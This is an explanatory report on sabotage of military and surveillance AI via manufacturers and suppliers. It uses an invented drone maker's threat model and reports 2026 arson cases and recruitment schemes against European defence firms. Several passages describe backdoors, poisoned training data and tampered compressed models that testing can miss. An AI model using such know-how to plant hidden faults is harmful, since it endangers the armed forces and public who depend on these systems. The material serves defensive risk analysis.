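# Sabotage of Military and Surveillance AI Through Its Manufacturers and Contractors

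## The supply chain of military and surveillance AI, and who might attack it

Military and surveillance AI is software trained on data to do tasks for armed forces, police and intelligence agencies, such as finding vehicles in drone footage, matching faces against a watch list or sorting intercepted messages. Governments buy much of it from private companies, often as part of a larger machine or service, and those companies buy chips, code, data and labour from others. An attacker who cannot reach a drone in flight or a police control room may still be able to reach a supplier. Attacks on arms factories are much older than AI, but AI adds new targets, such as datasets and trained models, where damage is harder to find than in a building or a machine tool.

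The prime contractor is the firm that signs the government contract, and the sub-tier suppliers below it provide parts, software, data or services. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, cites a Department of Defense estimate of over 200,000 suppliers behind the department's weapons and other goods. The department has contracts with the companies at the top. A firm three or four levels down may have no dealings with any government and may not know what its part goes into.

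### From the chip to the field update

The Plover, an invented small reconnaissance drone, illustrates the supply chain. Its maker, Calder Aerial, has 300 employees and one main customer, an army. An onboard model detects vehicles in the camera image, so the drone keeps working when jamming cuts its radio link.

Calder buys the processor, the memory and the camera from commercial electronics firms, which sell similar parts to makers of phones and cars. The army can test whether a chip performs to its specification, but finding out where the chip came from is much harder. The Pentagon estimates that 88 per cent of microelectronics production, and 98 per cent of assembly, packaging and testing, happens outside the United States, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and China. Yet the main federal procurement database lists the United States as the place of manufacture for nearly all of the $1.3 billion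 of microcircuits the department bought in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The database covers finished goods but not the chips inside them.

The real system in GAO's audit most similar to the Plover is the MQ-9 Reaper, a much larger American drone. Officials mapped its prime contractor and three tiers of suppliers, and found firms mainly in the United States, with some in Europe. A separate, deeper analysis found Chinese involvement further down. For the F-35 fighter, after five years of work, the department knew the country of origin of first- and second-tier suppliers for 30,000 of 40,000 parts, but officials estimated that they had this information for less than a tenth of all the firms that supply components and raw materials for those parts. When the Defense Logistics Agency asked 63 suppliers for such data, 22 declined or did not reply, some because no contract obliged them to answer and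 some because they would not share proprietary information.

Calder did not write most of the software that runs on the chip. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined a typical AI system assembled from 48 open-source projects. Those projects directly depended on 4,664 outside packages, which depended on others in turn, bringing the total to 11,508. The outside packages contained nearly four lines of code for every line in the 48 projects. The system includes training tools and servers that a drone does not carry, so Calder's count would be lower, but Calder relies on outside code in the same way.

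An inspector can at least read code. For some programs, the inspector can also run a stronger check by compiling the source again under the same conditions and comparing the result's hash (a short digital fingerprint) with that of the delivered file. A mismatch reveals tampering. But the KTH system has about 392 million lines of code, and no buyer reads that much.

To train the model, Calder needs many thousands of aerial pictures with every vehicle marked. The army supplies some footage, a data company sells more, and an outside firm does the marking. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, lists outsourced marking among its "grey zones", where nobody is sure who controls the work or answers for it. The army can look at a sample of the pictures and compare hashes to check that the files arrived intact. But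 a matching hash can't reveal changes made before the source published the data, as New Zealand's NCSC notes in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance co-sealed by security agencies from seven countries. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) compares outside data to hardware components, because either can carry an attack from upstream, and says that reliably detecting hostile data is an open research problem.

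Calder downloads a general vision model from a public repository and trains it further on its own pictures. The largest such repository, Hugging Face, held over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to Melina Beykou's guest commentary for RUSI, *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*. The model is the part of the supply chain that the buyer can inspect least, because it is a file of numbers, and reading them does not show how the model will behave. The buyer cannot check the file by retraining the model either. Tiny differences in the order of calculations add up over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different numbers. A hash can therefore prove that the army received the file Calder sent, but not how Calder, or the stranger who published the original model, produced it.

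The army's main recourse is to test the model on pictures that Calder has never seen. This catches general weakness but can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a chosen input sets off. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes to check every step that gives the same result each time, such as cleaning the data or converting the file, and reserving supervised conditions for the training run itself. One conversion matters a good deal for a drone because a model trained on large computers is too big for a small chip, so an engineer compresses it by storing its numbers less precisely. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists this conversion as a separate point of attack. If the army tests only the full-size model, the version that flies on the drone goes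 untested.

Assembly is the most visible stage because the army can send people to the plant. For example, American officials visiting Lockheed Martin, the F-35's prime contractor, noticed that robotic arms on the assembly line came from a German manufacturer that now had a Chinese owner. The investigation found no effect on safety or quality but raised cybersecurity concerns, and the company took the robots off the internet. After assembly, drones pass through carriers and warehouses whose staff had no part in making them. The army can check seals and serial numbers and fly a few drones on arrival, but it cannot take every drone apart.

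The supply chain continues after delivery. A model that did well in June can do badly in January because the season has changed or the enemy has repainted its vehicles. Calder therefore sends retrained versions to the field, each of which uses new data and code and has been compressed again. If a drone maker relies on a model that another company hosts, that company can change the model without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months, and users could not go back to the earlier version. Unlike ordinary software, which tends to stop with an error when a part no longer fits, an AI system usually keeps running and returns plausible answers, so the first sign of trouble in the Plover might be a crew's sense that it has been missing things lately.

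In a police camera network, by contrast, the cameras stay in public places for years and the software often runs on the vendor's own servers, so the police may have no single delivery to inspect. The police themselves usually supply one of the network's most sensitive inputs, the watch list of faces.

Most official and academic advice begins with a list. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds where the datasets came from and how the developer trained the model. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) argues for requiring an AI bill of materials in American defence purchases, because model weights can carry backdoors or the effects of tampered data into equipment in service. New Zealand's NCSC tells buyers to require both lists. An inventory lets an army find, within hours, every drone that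 contains a part it no longer trusts. It does not identify which parts are bad, and it is reliable only if the supplier filled it in honestly.

It is hard to say how often buyers have even this much visibility. In Plexal and GCSCC's survey, 78 per cent of respondents reported limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain, but that is only about 14 of 18 people. The American audit of weapon parts is much stronger evidence and also suggests that visibility is limited. According to the RUSI commentary, existing security requirements in defence procurement only partly cover the hosted services, third-party models and data choices upstream.

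### What counts as sabotage

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a product, or to the means of making it, so that the user goes without the product or cannot rely on it. British law had no offence of that name until section 12 of the *National Security Act 2023*. A prosecutor must show that the accused did something that damaged an asset, intended the damage or was reckless about it, and knew or ought to have known that their purpose was prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The prosecutor must also show that a foreign power was behind the act or was to benefit from it. Under the Act, damage includes destruction, alteration, contamination and any loss of availability or reliability, even a temporary one. Assets include information, so corrupting a training set can qualify. A failure to act can also qualify. The government's factsheet on the offence, *Sabotage*, gives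 the hypothetical case of a contractor at a nuclear energy company who leaves out compulsory safety procedures on a foreign power's instructions.

The British offence of sabotage requires a foreign link, which makes it narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. A protester or a resentful engineer who acts alone commits some other crime, such as criminal damage. American law requires intent to injure, interfere with or obstruct the national defence. *Destruction of national-defense materials, national-defense premises, or national-defense utilities* carries up to 20 years in prison, and more if someone dies. A related section, *18 USC 2156*, applies to anyone who makes defence material "in a defective manner" with that intent, including the manufacturer itself.

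Espionage takes information and leaves the product working. One intrusion can serve both espionage and sabotage, since a person who can copy a design file can often change it. The British factsheet describes pre-positioning, in which states install harmful software and leave it idle for later use. Until someone activates that software, a defender may be unable to tell whether the intrusion is espionage or sabotage.

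Accidents are a harder case because they can produce the same symptoms as sabotage. Suppose the Plover fails to notice vehicles in snow. Perhaps Calder had too few winter pictures, or perhaps someone at the marking firm deliberately left the winter vehicles unmarked. New Zealand's NCSC lists poor data and poisoned data separately and notes that poor data is not an intentional attack, but *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of developers' own reports that shares its main title with the Plexal work, counts both adversarial and accidental conditions as security issues. Grouping them makes sense for the engineer who has to repair the drone, but a prosecutor, or a government considering retaliation, needs evidence of intent, which can't be found in the model.

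A lawful refusal to supply also leaves the user without the product. A company may decline a contract or sell its model only for certain uses, and a state may restrict exports, as China did in 2024 with gallium and germanium, two elements that military electronics need. Whoever refuses does so openly and damages nothing, and the customer knows about the refusal and can look for another supplier. The dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concerns the boundary between refusal and sabotage.

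Sabotage can stop or delay a product (an availability attack) or let it arrive but change what it does (an integrity attack). Security agencies also use "availability poisoning" for tampering that degrades a whole model, but that counts as an integrity attack here because the model still arrives. The victim of an availability attack knows about it the same day, can count the missing drones and can start replacing them. An integrity attack may keep doing harm until someone notices, and the army then has to work out which other drones have the same fault.

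Suspicion alone can stop deliveries. In 2023 and 2024 Lockheed Martin reported that some F-35s contained Chinese magnets, which American law prohibits. Nobody had sabotaged anything, and officials decided that the magnets posed no safety risk. Production still stopped for about six months each time, by one official's account, and payments to the contractor stopped too. An attacker who could raise credible doubts about a component might cause the same delay without touching the aircraft.

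### Who might attack, and what they want

| Attacker | Access to the supply chain | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile state in peacetime | Intelligence officers, agents, paid recruits, hackers, companies under its influence | Slow an opponent's deliveries while denying responsibility; place faults for later use |
| Wartime enemy | The same, plus missiles and drones against factories | Reduce the weapons that reach the front; make them fail in battle |
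| Protest group | Sites and offices that anyone can find; sometimes a sympathiser on the staff | End a contract or an export; win publicity |
| Criminals | Weakly protected computer networks, in any industry | Money; the stoppage is a means of extortion |
| Insider | Lawful daily access to designs, data, tools or test records | Revenge, conscience, or payment or threats from someone else |
| The supplier itself | Full control of the product and its updates | Obedience to its own government, leverage over the customer, objection to the use |

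The rows overlap. A state can hire a criminal, recruit an insider or pressure a supplier, and it can make its attack look like someone else's work (a false flag). An insider doesn't need to break in, and so poses a different kind of threat from a protester, even when they share a cause. The supplier is the most unusual attacker because it can sabotage a system just by sending an update, while every other attacker has to get past the supplier's defences. It also has the most to lose, since discovery would probably end its business with the government it sabotaged and with many others.

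The simplest aim is to stop production. How much this helps the attacker depends on how many drones the army has in stock and whether a second plant can make more. Raising costs works more slowly. After an attack, the firm pays for guards, higher insurance premiums and extra checks, and passes what it can on to the government. Reserve capacity is expensive even without sabotage. The Pentagon committed about $6.5 billion to 828 projects between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 through the investment programmes it uses to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

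Intimidation works best on people and firms that can leave the defence business. Guards can protect Calder's building, but an engineer can still find another job and an investor can sell. Many firms in the defence industry have civilian customers as well, and a small parts maker that earns 5 per cent of its income from defence can drop that work at little cost. A prime contractor can't, because it depends on government contracts. Intimidation is therefore likely to be most effective against small suppliers at the bottom of the chain, where the loss of one firm may go unnoticed until a part runs out.

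An attacker who wants equipment to fail when its user most needs it must plan years ahead, hide a fault in the equipment, and wait. A routine software update may remove the fault by chance before it is used. The fault is most valuable on the first day of a war and loses much of its value once used, because defenders then look for it. Few attackers other than states have the patience or money for such an operation.

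It is easier to damage people's trust in a system than to damage the system itself. Smith and Ingram observe that, besides the traditional aims of gaining access and stealing data, attackers may try to slow an AI system down or flood it with false alarms until people stop relying on it. If the Plover reports twenty tanks where there are two, its crew will soon ignore it even when it is right. A public claim of sabotage, true or false, can cause the same loss of confidence.

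Some attackers target drones only to change government policy. A protest group may want an export licence withdrawn. A foreign state may commission arson in a country that supports its enemy, to make that support look dangerous. Whether these attacks succeed depends on how ministers and voters respond, which the attackers do not control.

### A threat model for the drone maker

A threat model describes who may attack, what they want, what access they have and what damage would follow. New Zealand's NCSC recommends that every organisation make one for its AI supply chain. The published surveys describe threats at length but seldom identify which ones should get the next share of the security budget. To decide that, a defender has to quantify the threats.

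All the numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not evidence of how often attacks really happen. For each event, Calder's security manager estimates the chance of it happening in a year and the combined damage to Calder and the army in millions of pounds, then multiplies the two to get an average yearly loss.

| Threat to Calder's own sites and networks | Chance per year | Damage (£m) | Average yearly loss (£m) | Rank |
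|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals lock the plant's computers for ransom | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 1 |
| A hostile state alters the drone's software or model | 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 2 |
| A paid recruit burns a warehouse | 4% | 20 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Protesters damage the plant | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 4 |
| An employee corrupts test records | 3% | 10 | 0.3 | 5 |

Protest damage is the most likely event but ranks fourth because repairs are quick. Altered software ranks second despite being the least likely, because the army would ground the whole fleet until engineers found the fault. Based on these figures, Calder should spend first on backups and on network security at its own plant.

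The manager next adds the smallest supplier, Tarn Mounts, which has nine employees and no security staff. Tarn makes the camera's stabilised mount and the software that steers it, and sells both to the camera company that supplies Calder. Nobody else makes a mount that fits. Tarn's software goes into every Plover as part of a finished camera that Calder does not open.

| Threat | Loss at Calder (£m) | Chance × damage at Tarn | Loss at Tarn (£m) | Both (£m) | New rank (old) |
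|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered software or model | 1.0 | 3% × 100 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1 (2) |
| Ransom attack | 2.0 | 25% × 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 (1) |
| Arson | 0.8 | 2% × 30 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3 (3) |
| Insider | 0.3 | 1% × 60 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4 (5) |
| Protest damage | 0.6 | 2% × 1 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 5 (4) |

The total doubles from £4.7 million to about £9.4 million, and altered software moves to the top. It would do the same damage as before, but the software is easier to alter at Tarn. A fire is less likely at Tarn than at Calder because few people have heard of the firm, but it would do more harm because the army would need about a year to approve a different mount. A ransom attack on Tarn costs little because the camera company keeps two months of mounts in stock. Protest drops to last place because protesters choose well-known firms.

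The new order is uncertain because altered software ranks above the ransom attack only if its yearly chance at Tarn is more than 1.5 per cent, and nobody at Calder could say with confidence whether the true figure is 1 or 3 per cent. Multiplying chance by damage also treats a 1 per cent chance of losing £100 million as equal to a 50 per cent chance of losing £2 million. An army that might lose its reconnaissance in the first week of a war would consider the rarer, larger loss worse. A manager who ranked by worst damage alone would have put altered software first in both tables.

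Even so, the exercise changes what Calder should buy. If testing each batch of cameras on an isolated bench cut the chance of altered software from Tarn getting through from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, it would save £2 million a year on average. A better fence that halved protest damage at Calder's plant would save £0.3 million. Calder can make that comparison only if it knows that Tarn exists, and it may not, because its contract is with the camera company.

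## Arson and other physical attacks by paid recruits

Arson ranked third among the threats to Calder Aerial, and stayed third after the manager added Tarn Mounts. Real drone makers in Europe had reason to worry about fire in 2026. Fires damaged sites in the Czech Republic, Poland and Germany, and Slovak police stopped a plot. Someone threw firebombs in a Munich street full of defence companies, and someone on Telegram offered $30,000 to anyone who would burn down a Polish plant. Officials suspect foreign intelligence services of commissioning some of these attacks. No verdicts had been reported by early December, and the accused in the most destructive case seem more like activists than paid recruits.

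### How a service hires an arsonist

German officials accuse Russia of using "low-level agents", whom The Straits Times' *Defence firms targeted in Germany arson attack* describes as people with little training who are usually paid small sums. Polish and Slovak investigators allege similar arrangements. In these schemes, a middleman for an intelligence service looks for someone to damage a target, sometimes in an open chat group, and gives instructions under a nickname. The recruit does the job, films it and asks for the money. Recruits may not know who the client is, and the state can deny involvement. Germany formally blamed Moscow for a drone carrying explosives that turned up in August near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport. Moscow rejected the accusation, according to Evertiq's *Fire at Rheinmetall construction site. Police suspect arson* (2026).

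The most detailed account of the hiring comes from a journalist at Vot Tak, the Russian-language service of Polish public television. Posing as a Belarusian who lived in Warsaw, he answered an advertisement for extra earnings that appeared in a Belarusian-language Telegram group on 4 October. As Super Express' *Rosyjski trop i zlecenie za tysiące dolarów* retells the investigation, he was first offered $1,000 for each car with Ukrainian number plates that he burned. When he showed no interest, he was offered tens of thousands of dollars and a Belarusian decoration to set fire to the Flytronic plant in Gliwice, which makes military drones and belongs to WB Group, a large private Polish arms company. The recruiter, who called himself "Joker", wanted a video of the fire, and someone else had already filmed the plant's surroundings.

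TVN24's *30 tysięcy dolarów za podpalenie zakładów w Gliwicach. Jest śledztwo* reports that prosecutors opened an inquiry on 21 October and handed it to Poland's Internal Security Agency, the ABW. Their summary, in RMF24's *Prokuratura wszczęła śledztwo w sprawie próby werbunku do podpalenia fabryki dronów* (2026), describes the same chat group, the sum of $30,000 and an unidentified suspect. But the prosecutors acted because of the media reports, so their summary is not independent confirmation. Vot Tak traced Joker's account to a phone number from Russia's Saratov region. The number is a weak lead, because the medal suggests Belarus and a fraudster could have made up the whole thing. Nobody has shown that Joker had $30,000 or meant to pay it.

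If the offer was genuine, the arrangement had clear advantages for a client. Joker promised the money for a successful fire, so he would have owed nothing to recruits who backed out. A successful fire can also do damage worth far more than the payment. The August fire at another WB plant, in Skarżysko-Kamienna, did at least 15 million zlotys (about $4 million) of damage, more than a hundred times the Gliwice offer. What the Skarżysko attackers were paid, if anything, is not public. The client also avoids risking a trained officer, and every similar firm in the country has to consider hiring guards.

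The scheme is vulnerable because an advertisement open to anyone also reaches journalists and police officers. A client who pays on results also needs proof of the attack, which police can use as evidence. In the Slovak case, police seized mobile phones, an action camera and a hand-drawn plan. They have not said what the camera was for, but a client like Joker would have wanted the attack filmed. Amateurs also make mistakes. In Munich, police put out one firebomb, made a second harmless and had two people in custody within a day.

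Arresting a recruit seldom leads investigators to the client, who can advertise for a replacement. The recruit's messages may reveal only a nickname and a phone number. To identify the client, investigators usually also need a traceable payment, a middleman who talks, or intelligence from inside the service behind the attack. Governments are often reluctant to produce such intelligence in court.

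### The cases of 2026

| Target | Date | Reported damage | Suspects | Status at the latest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPP Holding, Pardubice, Czech Republic | 20 March | Hundreds of millions of crowns | 11 detained | Terrorism case; eight in Czech custody, three arrested in Poland (December) |
| Drone plant, Haniska, Slovakia | Plot announced 26 August | None | Four charged | Investigation open (October) |
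| WB Electronics, Skarżysko-Kamienna, Poland | 31 August | At least 15 million zlotys | Two accused, both at large | Accused of working for a foreign intelligence service (November) |
| Street by Rohde & Schwarz and Helsing, Munich, Germany | Night before 3 September | No major damage | Two arrested | Investigation into attempted arson (September) |
| Flytronic, Gliwice, Poland | October | None | Nobody identified | Inquiry into recruitment (October) |
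| Rheinmetall building site, Calden, Germany | 30 October | Three construction vehicles | Nobody identified | Police suspect arson (October) |

Czech, Slovak and Polish investigators charge a particular person to open a prosecution against them, and a prosecutor decides later whether to send the case to trial. A charge in these countries is therefore an earlier and weaker step than a British or American reader might assume.

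Slovak police stopped an arson attack on a drone factory before anyone lit a fire. The police office for organised crime found the suspects using initial information from the Slovak Information Service and Military Intelligence, as Rádio RSI English's *Police Thwart Arson Attack on Drone Factory* reported on 26 August. About 70 people might have been working in the building at the planned time, and the production hall held property worth tens of millions of euros. Investigators charged three foreigners with preparing the attack together "on commission". Two were in Slovakia, and German authorities detained the third under a European Arrest Warrant.

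By 28 September the number of people charged had risen to four, according to Rádio RSI English's *Four Charged Over Alleged Arson Plot Targeting Plant Near Prešov*. Teraz.sk's *Súd vzal do väzby Lotyša, ktorého zadržali pre podpaľačský útok* (2026) reported that a court sent a Latvian to pre-trial custody in mid-October. The phrase "on commission" is an allegation that somebody ordered the fire, but the police have not named a client in these announcements. A business rival or a criminal gang can commission arson, as can a state.

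The Skarżysko-Kamienna plant, which makes drone parts, caught fire at night while it was closed. The burglar alarm went off and a camera recorded someone in a balaclava, according to naTemat's *Pożar w WB Electronics. Prokuratura mówi o "charakterze terrorystycznym"* (2026). Firefighters needed about two hours, and no one was hurt. Cakirtekin (2026), of the Turkish agency Anadolu, quoted WB the same day as calling the fire "minor". TVN24's *Pożar w Skarżysku-Kamiennej. Jest śledztwo w sprawie "udziału w działalności obcego wywiadu"* reported that prosecutors valued the damage, mainly to storage rooms, at 15 million zlotys or more, and that a company spokesman expected no delays for the Polish army. The offence under investigation, sabotage or terrorist crime on behalf of a foreign intelligence service, carries a sentence of ten years to life.

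In November RMF24's *To oni wywołali pożar w fabryce dronów w Skarżysku-Kamiennej* identified the accused as a woman and a man, both Serbian citizens. Investigators allege that they belonged to an organised criminal group working for a foreign service. Of the six cases, this is the one in which investigators have most directly accused particular people of working for a state, which RMF24 does not name. Rzeczpospolita's *Pożar w fabryce dronów w Skarżysku-Kamiennej. Poszukują Serbów* adds, from the newspaper's own information, that the arsonist seemed to know where a fire would hurt the firm most. Reconnaissance, inside help or luck could explain that.

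Both suspects left Poland after the fire. A European Arrest Warrant binds only European Union members, which Serbia is not, so Polish authorities also sought an Interpol red notice, which asks police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a person. According to RMF24's reporter, Interpol refused, arguing that the factory also supplies Ukraine and that nobody could guarantee the accusations were impartial during the war, so a notice would compromise its neutrality. If Interpol applies the same reasoning elsewhere, people who attack firms that arm a country at war will be harder to pursue once they leave the Union.

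The Munich attackers may have been targeting either of two companies. Bavarian public radio reported that the firebombs landed on a construction site belonging to Rohde & Schwarz, a military electronics firm. Helsing, which makes drones for Ukraine, has its headquarters across the street. Rohde & Schwarz said its site was "not affected". Police arrested two Bulgarians, a man of 38 and a woman of 28, at a petrol station and said they suspected a political motive. Bavaria's interior minister linked the incident to the Leipzig drone and two attacks on power substations that week. He cited the timing and the type of target, which justify investigating whether the attacks had a common client but do not establish that they did.

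Even less is known about an apparent arson attack in Calden, near Kassel, where Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, is building a logistics centre and a drone testing site at a cost of more than €260 million. Three construction vehicles burned there before dawn on 30 October, and machinery parked nearby was also damaged. Police are considering a political motive. The culprit could have been someone working for a foreign client, a local opponent of the arms industry or an ordinary vandal.

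### Whose fire was it in Pardubice?

To attribute a fire, investigators must establish that somebody set it, who did, and whether anyone else was behind it. Before dawn on 20 March, a fire gutted a storage hall of LPP Holding in Pardubice, about 100 kilometres east of Prague, and spread to the offices next door. The police were soon sure it was arson. The company said it would have to demolish both buildings, according to 444's *Három embert letartóztattak a csehországi fegyvergyár felgyújtása miatt, terrorcselekménnyel gyanúsítják őket* (2026).

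A group calling itself the Earthquake Faction claimed responsibility the same day. RFE/RL's *Fire At Czech Arms Producer With Ukraine Ties Investigated As Terror Attack* reported that the group called the site a "key production center" for Israeli weapons. The group objected to LPP's supposed work with Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company whose British sites other activists have raided. Soon after the alarm, several Czech journalists received messages from an address on the same internet domain as the group's website. The group also published a video of the attack. Whoever ran the website was therefore almost certainly in contact with the people who lit the fire, but the messages and video did not show who they were or whether they had a sponsor.

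Unnamed sources soon told the Czech outlet Seznam Zprávy that security officials were considering whether the fire was a false flag attack, with the group serving as cover for another organisation or a state. The Earthquake Faction had no traceable history. Its Telegram channel was a day old at the time of the fire, and The Insider's *Задержанные в Чехии за поджог завода по производству БПЛА оказались анархисты* pointed out that European activist groups seldom begin on Telegram. The group's stated anti-Israeli motive also looked doubtful. LPP said that it had never made Israeli drones and that its planned work with Elbit had never started, because the Czech defence ministry cancelled the tender. The company made drones for Ukraine and had reportedly planned to test a new cruise missile there early in the year, so someone who wanted to hurt Ukraine could have chosen the same building and used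 an anti-Israeli slogan to hide the motive.

None of this is strong evidence of a false flag. People who plan a serious crime have good reasons to use a new name and a new channel, and activists can be mistaken about a target. LPP and Elbit signed an agreement in 2023, and anyone who read about the deal but not its collapse could have thought it was still in place.

The arrests then supported the group's own account. The first two people in Czech custody were an American man and a Czech woman with anarchist and pro-Palestinian views, according to The Insider, and the man shouted "Free Palestine!" on his way into court. *Policie obvinila z terorismu podezřelé ze zapálení areálu v Pardubicích* (Krásná, 2026) reported that police charged the suspects with a terrorist attack and participation in a terrorist group. Neither offence, as described, involves a payment, a middleman or a foreign service.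 On present evidence, the Pardubice attack was more likely a political act by people who believed in the cause than a job done for a paying client.

A state could still have played some part, perhaps by encouraging sincere activists through someone they took for a comrade. Those activists would give the same account in court as activists who had acted alone. Messages or money from outside the group would be evidence of state involvement, but none has become public. In December, Metro.cz's *Soud v Pardubicích nechal 3 obviněné ve vazbě* repeated that, according to the media, the security services were also checking whether the attack was a false flag. The wording closely resembles a sentence in Krásná's March article, so it may have been copied from older coverage and may not mean that detectives are still investigating the possibility.

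On 24 March the group threatened to publish company papers unless LPP cut its ties with Elbit by 20 April and condemned the occupation of Palestine, as The Insider's *U.S. citizen among the suspects in arson attack against Czech drone maker* reported. When the deadline passed, the papers turned out to be fairly ordinary service documents with no direct proof that LPP worked for Elbit, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Ve vazbě i kvůli rasismu?*. LPP said that the burned buildings had held no equipment for making Elbit's drones or LPP's own MTS drones, and that it was still supplying its strike drones to Ukraine.

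One of the accused, a 25-year-old Egyptian student, denies guilt and says the authorities are holding him for his activism. His lawyer calls the evidence laughable. It reportedly includes a post from the day after the fire in which the student advised activists what to do if the police approached them. Such advice is lawful and is weak evidence of arson, but the defence has an incentive to describe only the weakest part of the file.

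Because the attack is classed as terrorism, the accused can be held for up to 16 months before trial, compared with eight months if the charge were only damage to property, the lawyer said in Aktuálně.cz's *„Propusťte politické vězně!“ V Hradci se demonstrovalo za obviněné z útoku*. They face up to 20 years in prison. A court extended custody for three of them in early December and was due to consider another's on 8 December.

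### What belongs in a count

The number of sabotage attacks counted in Europe depends heavily on the criteria for including them, and two more Polish fires are hard to classify. A Lublin plant of JFG Composites, which makes composite materials for the aviation industry, burned the day before the Skarżysko fire. A toy warehouse in Gdynia burned about 200 metres from another WB site. wPolityce.pl's *Seria pożarów i aktów sabotażu w Polsce oraz Niemczech. Co je łączy?* (2026) listed both fires alongside the one in Skarżysko, which the Polish prime minister had called deliberate sabotage. Money.pl's *Serwer z monitoringiem zniszczony. Nowe informacje po pożarze* (2026) reported that the Lublin fire destroyed the server holding the camera recordings and that police could not read the data. Investigators may therefore never see whether anyone was there.

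| Rule for counting a case | Cases that qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A court has convicted someone | None | 0 |
| Investigators have charged or accused particular people | Pardubice, Haniska, Skarżysko | 3 |
| The same, or police have made an arrest | Add Munich | 4 |
| The same, or authorities suspect a deliberate attack or plot | Add Gliwice and Calden | 6 |
| The same, or the press has listed it as part of a series | Add Lublin and Gdynia | 8 |

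The count also depends on what evidence of foreign involvement is required. Polish prosecutors are investigating two of the eight cases, in Skarżysko and Gliwice, as possible work for foreign intelligence. No court has found that a foreign service commissioned any of the eight. Calling them all Russian attacks would mean relying on suspicions, including some that the authorities have not voiced.

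The share of incidents that concern defence firms depends just as much on how they are classified. wPolityce.pl's list contains five incidents: the three Polish fires, an attempt to sabotage German energy infrastructure, and an explosive device beside an electricity substation near the Polish border. WB is certainly a defence firm, so the share is at least one in five. It rises to two in five if an aviation supplier counts, and to three in five if the toy warehouse was also a near miss. Five incidents from a few days are far too few to estimate a share for Europe. A larger dataset would need consistent rules for classifying such cases and for counting foiled plots. Otherwise a country with good intelligence services could seem to suffer more sabotage than a neighbour that never learns of the plots against it.

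### Protecting the plant, and paying for it

In Skarżysko the protective systems detected the intruder, and WB said that all its procedures and safety systems had worked as they should, but the firm still lost millions. Alarms and cameras summon help and record what happened, but they do not stop someone who needs only a few minutes. Guards who can reach the building quickly may stop the attacker, and fire doors and sprinklers limit the loss if they don't. A firm like Calder would also benefit from dividing critical stock between two buildings. The fire in Pardubice spread from the hall to the offices, and the one in Lublin destroyed the recordings, so storing copies of records and recordings off the premises would be a cheap precaution.

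Fences are less effective against attacks from the street, such as the one in Munich, and a building site like Calden has vehicles in the open long before its walls are finished. Only the Slovak case ended before the attackers reached the factory, because of intelligence work that no company can buy for itself.

After the Pardubice fire the Czech interior minister, Lubomir Metnar, told members of parliament that security at the site had been pitiful, citing police and other officers who had been there. LPP said that it had complied with the security requirements and had since strengthened its protection. Both statements can be true if the requirements were low. The minister's criticism implies that guarding the site was LPP's job, and there is a fair case for making arms firms pay for their own security. They profit from the contracts, they know their own buildings, and a firm that bears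 the cost of a fire has a reason to prevent one. If the state paid for everything, it would subsidise careless firms too.

The argument is much weaker for a small supplier. In the Tarn Mounts example, a fire has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost Calder and the army £30 million. Suppose Tarn's own loss, after insurance, would be £2 million, and a night guard and better alarms would cost £150,000 a year and halve the chance of a fire. The protection would save Calder and the army £300,000 a year on average, but it would save Tarn only £20,000. Tarn would sensibly refuse to buy it, although the supply chain as a whole would gain.

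A legal duty to pay would not solve this, because Tarn could raise its prices, or give up defence work and leave the army without mounts. It makes more sense for Calder or the army to pay for the extra protection, since they get most of the benefit. The army could cover it in the contract price and set a minimum standard in return. A large manufacturer owns much of what a fire would destroy and can spread the cost of guards over many contracts, so the state has less reason to pay for its ordinary security, and public money does more good at small suppliers like Tarn.

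## Break-ins and property damage by protest groups

Protesters in Britain have waged a much longer campaign against Elbit Systems, the Israeli arms company whose abandoned plans with LPP seem to have drawn arsonists to Pardubice. The protest group Palestine Action carried out 385 actions in five years, according to a lawyer for its co-founder quoted in The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026). Activists often blocked entrances or sprayed red paint, but in a few raids they smashed military equipment with sledgehammers. The government banned the group as a terrorist organisation in July 2025. In June 2026 a judge found a "terrorist connection" in the crimes of four people who had raided an Elbit factory near Bristol.

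### How the pressure is meant to work

These campaigns try to make an arms firm too troublesome for its owners to keep running and for other businesses to serve. Palestine Action wanted to shut Elbit down in Britain and end what it regarded as British complicity in Israeli war crimes. It hoped either to intimidate Elbit into leaving or to make the government expel it, according to *R v Head and others* (Johnson, 2026), a ruling by the judge who tried the Bristol case. In its "underground manual", the group told activists that the most important thing was to tarnish the target and apply pressure. It also advised them to film what they did so that every other target could see it.

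Insurers paid out £1.175 million after the Bristol raid. An insurer that expected one such raid every ten years would need about £117,500 a year in extra premiums to cover it. The activists believed the factory was worth £25 million, in which case it could probably cover the increase. A landlord or cleaning company that earns less than £117,500 a year from the site might prefer another customer.

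The Court of Appeal's *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) notes that Palestine Action also targeted companies it thought helped Elbit operate, including Barclays and JP Morgan. Banks, like small suppliers with mostly civilian customers, can drop an arms firm and lose little.

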